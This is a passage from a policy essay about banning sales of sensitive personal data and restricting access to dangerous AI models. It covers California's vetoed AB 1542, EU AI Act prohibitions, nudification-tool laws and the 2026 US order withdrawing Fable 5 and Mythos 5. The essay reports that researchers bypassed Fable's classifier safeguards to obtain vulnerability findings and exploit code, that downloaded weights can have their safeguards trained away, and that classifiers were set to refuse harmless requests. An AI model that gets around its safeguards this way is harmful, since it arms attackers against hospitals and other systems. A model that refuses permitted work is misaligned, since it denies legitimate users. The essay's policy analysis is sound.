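The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has done more so far by acting against individual companies. In January 2024 it announced orders barring X-Mode's successor from selling sensitive location data and a firm called InMarket from selling any precise location data. In December it reached a similar settlement with Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had sold phone locations to the government. That order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Within weeks, hackers said they had stolen Gravy's data and threatened to publish it. A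 ban on sales doesn't prevent theft, but a broker that couldn't sell location data would have had little reason to store it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, proposed a rule in 2024 limiting brokers' sales of financial data and Social Security numbers. It withdrew the proposal under President Trump.

### What California's bill would have changed

California already lets people tell a company to stop selling their data, and to limit its use of sensitive data to what they would reasonably expect. The sale is legal unless they object. Assemblymember Christopher Ward introduced AB 1542 in January 2026 to reverse this for sensitive data. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the data the bill covered included Social Security numbers, precise location, religion, union membership, health, immigration status, and genetic and biometric data.

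The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026), provides that a business or its contractors "shall not sell or share sensitive personal information to a third party". California law defines sharing as passing data on for advertising that follows people from one site or app to another, whether or not anyone pays. The bill would therefore have barred companies from passing on sensitive data for this kind of advertising even for free, but they could still have given it away for other purposes.

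The ban had three exceptions, some much more important than others. A commercial credit agency could sell a Social Security number to show that somebody owns a business. A company could disclose a person's data at her direction, which California law doesn't count as a sale. And the ban didn't cover sensitive data collected or processed "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer", because Ward put it in a section of the privacy act that doesn't apply to such data.

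That last exception could have mattered a lot for AI. Suppose a gym scans its members' faces to open the door, then sells the scans to a developer that is training a face recognition system. The gym could argue that it never tried to infer anything about anyone, and the developer could argue that it only wanted the system to match faces. A regulator might have rejected these arguments, but Ward could have prevented them by putting the ban in its own section.

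The bill passed the Assembly by 42 votes to 19 in May, one more than the 41 it needed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026). The Senate passed it 31–4 on 28 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 44–19 two days later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill's Senate vote was four above that threshold, but its final Assembly vote was ten short.

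### Whether consent has lost its meaning

A coalition including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Equal Rights Advocates and a large union, SEIU California, argued that people get "so many consent requests that they have lost their meaning". Companies seldom explain who will receive the data, and they often require people to agree before they can use the product. Nobody can get the data back after a sale.

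There is good evidence that people don't use the choices they have now. Before California created a single place to send deletion requests, the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog found that under 1% of the state's residents had exercised their privacy rights with major data brokers. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited.

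People who ignore these rights still seem to care who has their data. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and by most estimates a majority refused, including people who would never have looked for a setting to block tracking.

This weakens the coalition's case as well as its opponents'. If people answer honestly when asked plainly, the state could require companies to ask and let them sell the data of those who say yes. The coalition's best reply is that Apple's question concerned one app and one kind of tracking. A broker may sell a woman's record to a hundred buyers over ten years, and no prompt could list them in advance. Like the narrator who licenses her voice for any purpose, she would be agreeing to uses she can't foresee, but without being paid.

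### Whether the ban removed a choice

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups made the opposite complaint and proposed an opt-in rule, under which a company could sell sensitive data only to third parties the consumer had agreed to. They said people already make similar choices when they let a phone share their location with some apps and not others.

The committee's staff answered that the bill would still let people direct a company to disclose their data, and Ward agreed to add a cross-reference making this clear, which is in the final text. David LeDuc nevertheless wrote to Newsom on 8 September for the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association of advertising technology companies, that the bill banned sales "regardless of the wishes of the consumer". His letter, *AB 1542* (2026), doesn't discuss the exception.

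Who is right depends on how directing a disclosure differs from consenting to one. A diabetic who taps a button to send her glucose readings to her clinic has clearly directed it. If she taps "accept all" to get past a screen, she has at most consented. A button labelled "share my readings with our health partners" would fall between the two. If tapping it counted as directing the disclosure, the ban would amount to an opt-in rule, and the business groups would have got most of what they wanted. If it didn't, they were right that some informed customers would lose an option.

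LeDuc said that a ban would stop many apps from performing critical functions. This seems exaggerated, because an app can give location data to a mapping company it has hired without selling the data to anyone. His argument about money was stronger, because location-based advertising pays for free apps. In Dworczak and colleagues' model of a shop that sells its records, a ban also raises prices.

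He also argued that targeted health advertising saves lives, citing a randomised trial in which tailored advertisements led people to look for more health information. Such trials are evidence that tailored advertisements work, but not that advertisers need to buy health data, since a search engine can show an advertisement for a screening test to someone who has just typed in her symptoms.

### Whether a ban favours the largest platforms

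The search engine example supports LeDuc's strongest argument. A company that owns the search engine, the phone software and the advertising system can target people using its own data without selling any. A small weather app has to pass its data to another company to do the same. If a law bans transferring data but not using it, the small app loses revenue and advertisers move to the larger company, which may hold far more sensitive data.

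Evidence from Europe suggests that privacy rules can strengthen the largest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week later, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

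The European regulation requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, but it doesn't ban sales. An opt-in law like the one LeDuc proposed could therefore have the same side effect, and people may also be more willing to consent to a company they have heard of. His argument works better against privacy law that covers only transfers than against bans in particular. Maryland limits what every company, including the platforms, does with sensitive data. That would remove the platforms' advantage, but free apps would also lose more revenue.

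### The veto

Newsom called the proposal a "categorical ban" and "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. The ban was categorical in that a person's consent would not have made a sale legal, but the bill allowed disclosures that people direct and exempted data that nobody uses to infer anything.

Whether the bill went too far depends on the alternative. Most state privacy laws require consent before a company processes sensitive data, and LeDuc acknowledged that California lagged behind them. Newsom could only sign or reject the bill as passed, so he couldn't turn the ban into an opt-in rule. His veto left California with a weaker rule than either side had proposed to him.

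On the same day, Newsom signed AB 883, which makes data brokers check the state's deletion platform every 30 days instead of every 45 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026*, 2026). Brokers must also delete data about elected officials and judges within 10 days of a request (Technology Law, *California Legislation*, 2026). From January 2027, another California law will require web browsers to offer a setting that tells every site not to sell the user's data (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2024. These measures make it easier for people to refuse the sale of their data, and they are a fair test of Newsom's view that choice can work. However, they still depend on people doing something about companies they have never heard of.

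Ward also wanted the bill because federal agencies, including the immigration service, have bought location data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Payment matters more here than in the other cases because it lets the agency avoid going to a judge. LeDuc replied that California law already forbids selling precise location to police if people wouldn't reasonably expect it. If so, the law isn't working well, since the purchases Ward described happened while it was in force. Even AB 1542 might have left a gap, because California's privacy act doesn't stop companies from cooperating with law enforcement, and a broker could have tried to describe a sale as cooperation.

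### The European view that data are not for trade

European lawyers object to the trade on the more basic ground that people have a fundamental right to the protection of their personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out this right in its own article, separate from privacy, and the European Data Protection Supervisor drew on it when it compared the market in data to the market in organs.

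Bart Custers and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue in *Priceless Data* (2022) that a fundamental right to data protection is at odds with trade in personal data. The details of EU law support them. A person can withdraw her consent at any time, and she can demand a copy of her data or ask for its deletion, whoever holds it. She can't sign these rights away. A company that pays for her data therefore never owns it outright, and she could withdraw her consent the day after taking the money.

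Václav Janeček and Malgieri had earlier reached a less absolute position, starting from the Roman idea of things outside commerce. They concluded that EU law permits transactions in personal data, subject to a "dynamically limited alienability rule". Whether a sale is lawful depends on the kind of data and the seller's legal basis, and the answer can differ between a person's sale of her own data and a company's later resale. A shopper might validly trade her purchase history for a discount, while the shop would need its own justification for selling the history to a broker. For health or biometric data, the shop would normally need her explicit consent. This rule describes the law better than the comparison with organs does, because explicit consent can't make a kidney sale legal.

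Companies still trade sensitive data in Europe. In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that an American broker had sent them 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany. The reporters could follow individuals to their homes, including some who worked in intelligence. The data were a free sample to advertise a subscription, so a ban on payment alone would not have covered the transfer. The EU's general rules probably did forbid it, but they didn't prevent it.

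In late 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee for Facebook and Instagram and letting the company use their data for advertising. Privacy campaigners said this put a price on a fundamental right. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a competition law for large platforms, on the grounds that users had no free option that used less of their data. The Commission objected to that particular choice but did not rule out all payment for privacy.

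Some people who accept that the trade exists think the law should recognise it and protect people who exchange their data for services, as the EU's 2019 directive does. Those who agree with Custers and Malgieri can answer that few people think the existence of an illegal kidney trade settles whether to legalise it. But illegal sales are a small part of kidney transplantation, whereas advertising based on personal data funds much of the internet. A principle that condemns all such advertising is unlikely to be enforced, and regulators may do better to concentrate on brokers, who have no relationship with the people whose data they sell.

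### What evidence there is that such bans work

No study has yet measured whether a state ban on selling sensitive data reduces harm, and the earliest broad ban has covered companies' data handling only since April 2026. Illinois has had its rule, section 15(c), since 2008, but it came with strict consent requirements and large damages, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

The best evidence comes from Apple's prompt asking iPhone users whether an app may track them. Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel, Devesh Raval and Huan Tang compared American postcodes with more and fewer iPhone users before and after Apple introduced it. Where the share of iPhone users was 10% higher, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3%. The study links less tracking to a reduction in a specific harm, which few privacy studies do. However, it is evidence for an opt-in rule, and a ban would have to reduce harm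 by more than an opt-in rule does to justify removing people's choice.

Researchers could test a ban directly by trying to buy the data. They could ask fifty brokers for the locations of phones in Maryland and in Pennsylvania, as the Duke team did for soldiers, and repeat the request every few months. If the Maryland records disappeared or became much more expensive, the ban would be affecting sales. If brokers stopped selling everywhere to keep their systems simple, this comparison would make the ban look useless, so the researchers would also need prices from before it began. They could also count how many apps still contain brokers' code. And they would have to check whether advertisers had moved to the large platforms, because then people's data would be sold less often without companies using it any less.

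Data on fraud complaints, stalking reports and insurance prices would come later and be harder to interpret. Some of the worst harm may also come from data outside the categories these laws protect. When police searched for the man accused of killing the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman in June 2025, they found a notebook listing websites that sell people's home addresses. California's definition of sensitive data doesn't include home addresses, and AB 1542 would have left those sales legal.

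## Selling access to dangerous AI capabilities

In the cases so far, a ban on sale would have protected the person whose face, voice or records were sold. When a company sells access to a powerful model, it gives up nothing personal and the customer usually gets what he paid for, so the people who need protection are outside the deal, such as patients whose hospital loses its records to an extortion gang using the model.

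Some AI products have almost no use except a harmful one, so a legislature can ban them with little effect on legitimate users. Models that find security flaws in software are harder to regulate, because a hospital's engineers need them as much as a gang attacking it does. Governments have mostly tried to control who can buy these models.

### Systems that the EU keeps off the market

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI practices that the EU considers too harmful. With some exceptions, these include manipulating people subliminally, scoring them on their social behaviour, guessing the emotions of workers or pupils, and building face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Most of the bans cover placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. According to Agent Liability EU, an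 unofficial guide to the act, a violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Clearview AI's American settlement let it keep selling searches to police in most states, but the EU's ban makes no exception for police. The entry on scraping describes how Clearview built its database.

Under one EU ban, police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, but companies may still sell them the equipment. A ban on sales would also have stopped the uses the EU wanted to allow, because the same cameras can be used legally in one operation and illegally in another.

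A company can't avoid Article 5 by charging nothing, because the act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 5 either. The main gap is amateurs. A student who posts a tool online with no business behind it may not be engaged in a commercial activity, and the act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

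### Tools that make sexual images of people

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of sixteen such websites in August 2024, said that people had visited them over 200 million times in six months. The person in the photograph is not part of the sale and usually has not consented.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. One covers systems that make or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), national law can provide a defence to the second for people who have a right to handle such material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Portuguese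 law firm Abreu Advogados, so nobody has yet had time to enforce them.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes three prohibitions in the new rules that negotiators agreed on in May. A company may not put a system on the market for the purpose of making such images, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Deployers, meaning people who use AI in their work, may not use a system to make them.

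In Britain, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in generating purported intimate images of adults. The section doesn't mention payment. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in a letter that the test is what a reasonable person would think the thing was made or supplied for. Labelling an app as entertainment therefore doesn't protect its seller.

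The section 99 offence is probably in force, because the government's legislation website doesn't label it "prospective". In July the site did put that label on *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), a separate offence about generators of child sexual abuse images. Section 99's start date is a little unclear. Tang (2026), in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, expected the act to take effect on 29 June 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says only certain provisions did.

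The UK government's May 2026 factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the Act criminalises previously legal models optimised to create abuse images. When the bill was before Parliament, the government described a ban on adapting, possessing, supplying or offering such a model, with up to five years in prison. Ministers can let chosen organisations possess one to test what models can do.

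The main American federal law on nonconsensual intimate images covers the images, not the tools used to make them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Some states go further. A California law in force since January 2026 lets victims sue companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does.

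| Rule | What it forbids | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover free supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original Article 5 list | Marketing, putting into service or using listed systems | Applied since February 2025 | Yes, in the course of a commercial activity |
| EU, new Article 5 bans | The same, for tools that make intimate images without consent or child abuse images | Applied since 2 December 2026 | Yes, on the same condition |
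| UK, section 99 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for intimate images of adults | Probably in force | Yes |
| UK, section 72 | Models optimised for child abuse images | Not in force as of July 2026 | Yes, and the bill also covered possession |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing the images | In force | It covers free publication but not supplying the tool |

These rules apply whether or not users pay, which is sensible because a site that gave its pictures away and earned its money from advertising would do the same damage. Payment matters more for enforcement, because most operators run these sites for money and California's law gives hosting and payment companies a reason to stop serving them.

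### When a general model counts as such a tool

The EU's rule on safety measures also applies to ordinary image generators. The law firm Paul Weiss says it covers a system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures against them. A company that sells an image generator for designing greeting cards would break this rule if customers could regularly use it to make nude pictures of a classmate. The British offence about adults probably wouldn't apply to that company, since no reasonable person would think it had made the generator to produce such pictures.

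The British test is easier to apply and does not restrict general models. The EU test covers more of the harm, but regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as adequate.

The hardest case will be a model with published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people who download a model can remove its safeguards by training it a little further. If removable safeguards don't count as adequate, the EU has in effect banned companies from publishing many capable image models. If they do count, a developer can comply while knowing that users will remove them. The British law at least covers whoever removes them, because adapting a model for this purpose is also an offence.

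### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave a preview version only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The partners in both programmes are approved buyers, and at first the companies decided whom to approve.

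On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners doing defensive work. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block harmful requests. Anthropic set them to refuse many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

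On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest AI models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

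The order gave no details of the security concern. It came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When the company later tested other models on them, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code.

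Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in those tests, but outsiders with less at stake had already made much the same point.

Two days after the order, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked the government in a letter to lift it. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatures. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, reported more than 100 by the next afternoon. The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese models were only months behind, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason.

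William Wright, who runs a British security firm and hadn't signed, thought the government's reaction showed that the worry about bypassing safeguards was real. But he thought the sudden cut-off was the wrong response, because it would cause chaos for any critical industries that had started to rely on the model.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, counted over 100 of them, including many of the largest American companies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

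In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models, quick notice of any serious bypass, and computing power for their research.

### What the order got wrong

The June order was meant to bar only some buyers, as in the example of Taney's land. It became a total ban because the seller couldn't tell the barred customers from the rest, and the same thing would probably have happened at any company that sells access to the general public.

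Nationality was also a poor way to judge who was dangerous. The order would have cut off a Dutch engineer who protects hospitals and left access open to an American extortionist. According to Reuters, the government was worried more narrowly about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But spies are among the customers most able to hide their nationality, and a general ban on foreigners wouldn't stop a spy using a borrowed American account.

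The weakest part of the order was its treatment of Mythos 5. The Amazon report concerned a way past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos was already available only to partners Anthropic had chosen. Withdrawing it took the stronger tool away from vetted defenders.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was shaky, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains. The Commerce Department used a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a listed group of countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

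American export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also treats releasing that technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department has long taken release to mean that the foreigner gets the technology itself, such as a program's source code. Someone who uses Fable types a request and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights. This is much like using a cloud computing service, which the department has not treated as an export.

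The government can reasonably reply that selling access may gradually give away the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also painstakingly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the law doesn't treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

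Whether access over the internet counts as an export matters for future rules because such access is the form of supply that a developer can best control. If it isn't an export, the government's strongest existing power, export control, doesn't cover it, and Congress would have to pass a law that does.

### Who chooses the customers now

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day the government eased the order on Mythos. Instead it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said publicly that officials had asked for this. In July the government let the broad release go ahead.

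CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were taking over from the companies in choosing partners. One anonymous source said future programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for security flaws, would decide which companies could have new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

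The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the executive order said it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and after that no developer could be sure it was safe to refuse a request. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a law from Congress. It says officials could now quietly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

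The White House is right that no statute requires a developer to ask permission, but this makes little difference to customers, who can't buy until officials are satisfied. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria, written refusals and a court to appeal to. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the lawsuit that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed in September to get it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

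Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, both want the rules set by statute. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The think tank wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

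### Controls on chips, and China's draft

The United States has much more experience in restricting sales of the chips that developers need to train and run large models. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports again on 16 November 2026 (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new rule restricts exports to data centres in the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Iran. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

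Chips are a better target for this sort of rule than software, because each one is a physical object that only one customer can have at a time, and very few companies make the best ones. But the department found that a company based in an embargoed country could use chips without buying them, through a data centre somewhere else. The rule therefore makes chip exporters and data centres check who ultimately owns or controls their customers. Reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have reached China suggest that a buyer can easily be a front for someone else.

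China proposed controls of its own in October 2026. According to news reports, the draft covers a list of AI technologies, some involving models. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

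This fits what Webster (2026) found two months earlier in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the next point, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thought the government meant both and had not yet decided how to balance them. The draft leans towards openness, but the licensing step would let officials stop a particular release.

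| Measure | Who needs permission | Access over the internet | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on model weights, January 2025 (withdrawn in May 2025) | Exporters of the most advanced private weights | Not the main target | Exempt |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, for any foreign national | Covered | Neither model has them |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Exporters of advanced chips to listed places | Covers some foreign data centres that rent out chips | Does not apply |
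| China's draft, October 2026 | Exporters of listed technologies | Exempt | Exempt if already public; simplified licence if new |

In the American order, Commerce treated access over the internet as the danger. The Chinese draft would not restrict such access, perhaps because a Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer at any time and earns money from that customer until then.

These measures all apply whether or not anyone pays. A company that gave a controlled chip to a laboratory in an embargoed country would break American law, just as it would by selling the chip.

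### Why a rule about payment fails for published weights

A ban on charging for a model would have the weakness discussed earlier, that the developer could publish it instead. Published weights make the problem worse in ways specific to software.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a legal analysis for the website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Suppose a government bans a developer from charging for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and the developer posts the weights online. Other companies can then run copies on their own servers and sell access, and the developer can't monitor what their customers do. The ban would have ended the only sale in which the seller had both the means and some reason to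 look for misuse.

Export law has a similar gap. American rules don't cover software that is already widely available, partly to protect free speech. The January 2025 rule on model weights followed that principle. As *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains, it controlled some private weights but excluded any that a developer had published. A company would therefore have needed a licence to sell its best model to one foreign bank, but not to publish it worldwide. The exemption makes sense for research papers, because its drafters wanted research to spread. It makes much less sense for a model that becomes more dangerous as more people get it.

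A government that wants to limit the spread of a model's weights has to act before they are published, while the developer still holds the only copies. After that, it can try to control the chips needed to run the model or the companies that host it. American officials have considered controlling the companies that host Chinese models. According to a commentary in Lawfare, there are proposals to make companies liable for hosting them, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called sanctions a possibility. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

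Pressure on hosting companies would mostly affect law-abiding customers. A criminal group with its own machines could still download the model weights from a server abroad. Chip controls are better at keeping a rival country from training a new model than at stopping a gang from running an existing one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Some critics of a ban on open-weight models still want those models regulated. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as private ones. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that closing down American open models would push universities, start-ups and smaller governments around the world towards Chinese ones. That is probably right as long as China keeps releasing open models, but it counts more against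 one country acting alone than against limits in general.

### The case for restricting access

The people at risk from a model like Mythos have no say in who buys access to it. The law limits who may have the smallpox virus for the same reason, and that reason applies whether access is sold or given away.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports some control over its sale. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also admits that probably no model's safeguards can be made impossible to bypass, and that someone will likely find a way to unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A company that earns money from each customer isn't the ideal judge of how much of that risk strangers should bear. Governments may also know things the company doesn't, such as that an apparent start-up is a front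 for a foreign intelligence service.

Restrictions can also help defenders directly if defenders get the model first. Suppose a company that makes hospital software can fix ten flaws a week, and a new model finds 200 in its product. If the company gets the model sixteen weeks before attackers have anything comparable, it can fix 160 of them by then. If everybody gets the model on the same day, all 200 are still unfixed when attackers start looking.

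About sixteen weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3. CNBC reported that K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. That judgement was about general performance, and K3 may be further behind at finding security flaws, so defenders may have had a head start longer than that.

### Whether restrictions disarm defenders

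If the hospital company in the same example had been among the partners that the June order cut off for nineteen days, it would have fixed about 27 fewer flaws before attackers caught up.

Michael Aaron Cody argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the government's reversal showed how hard it is to maintain such a restriction while similar abilities are available elsewhere. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs a security company, told SC Media that attackers don't obey the policies that defenders do. When Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that strict American rules could cause the United States to lose the AI race because other countries won't follow them. A second commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

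These arguments are strong against the June order, but they don't work against every restriction. If other models are as good as Mythos, defenders lose little when it is restricted, because they can switch to another. The security experts who wrote that Mythos was "not uniquely good" therefore weakened their own claim that losing it was dangerous. Their description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that no other model is as effective. If Mythos is much better than the rest, restricting it denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

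The objection depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily than defenders, and they can. A hospital or bank may take months to approve a new supplier, and many have rules against sending their code to a Chinese company. A criminal gang has no such approval process. Sudden withdrawals therefore harm defenders even when good substitutes exist, but this is a much weaker argument against a restriction that is in place before anyone relies on the model.

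The main factual question is how much a particular model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. On its first criterion, which is close to this question, a technique scores low if weaker, widely available tools would help the attacker just as much. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, so the case for withdrawing Fable was weak.

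A scale written by the companies it would be used to judge needs an independent check. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide one. It tested Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

The case for restricting access to a model also weakens as its rivals catch up. In April, limiting Mythos to vetted defenders was well justified because no comparable model was on sale. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, the limit mostly burdens honest customers and should end. Officials who restrict a model need a way to tell when others match it, especially open-weight models, which no government can recall once they are released.

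## Writing a ban and checking that it works

Virginia and Maryland both ban companies from selling people's precise location, but they define a sale differently. If a weather app sends its users' movements to a data broker in exchange for free software, Maryland counts that as a sale, but Virginia doesn't because the broker paid no money.

### What counts as a sale

The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* limits a sale to an exchange of data "for monetary consideration". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives trading data for free software as an example of what this leaves out. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) adds "other valuable consideration", which covers almost anything of value.

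| What the company does with the data | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps them for another company's data | Not a sale | Sale |
| Trades them for free software or analysis | Not a sale | Sale |
| Trades them for shares in the buyer | Probably not a sale | Sale |
| Passes them to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy | Exempt | Exempt |
| Passes them to a sister company | Exempt | Exempt only for a service the person asked for |
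| Keeps them, trains a model and sells the model | Not a sale | Not a sale, but a separate rule limits the use of sensitive data |

A rule that covers only sales for money is easy to apply, because an investigator can look for the payment in the accounts. It also spares hospitals that pool their records and small websites that use free tools to count visitors. But companies often trade data for something other than money. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the California Attorney General accused it of selling data without telling its customers. Sephora had let other companies track shoppers on its website in exchange for better-targeted advertising. The California Attorney General (2024) later settled a similar case with the delivery company DoorDash, which had shared customers' data with other businesses in exchange for the chance to advertise to those businesses'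 customers.

The broader wording is vaguer. California's law didn't define "valuable consideration", according to an early article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sephora and DoorDash both settled, so neither case produced a ruling on what the term means. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), Alabama's new law generally doesn't treat transfers for analytics or certain marketing services as sales. This may exempt deals much like Sephora's. For data, a broad definition with a few narrow exemptions is probably best.

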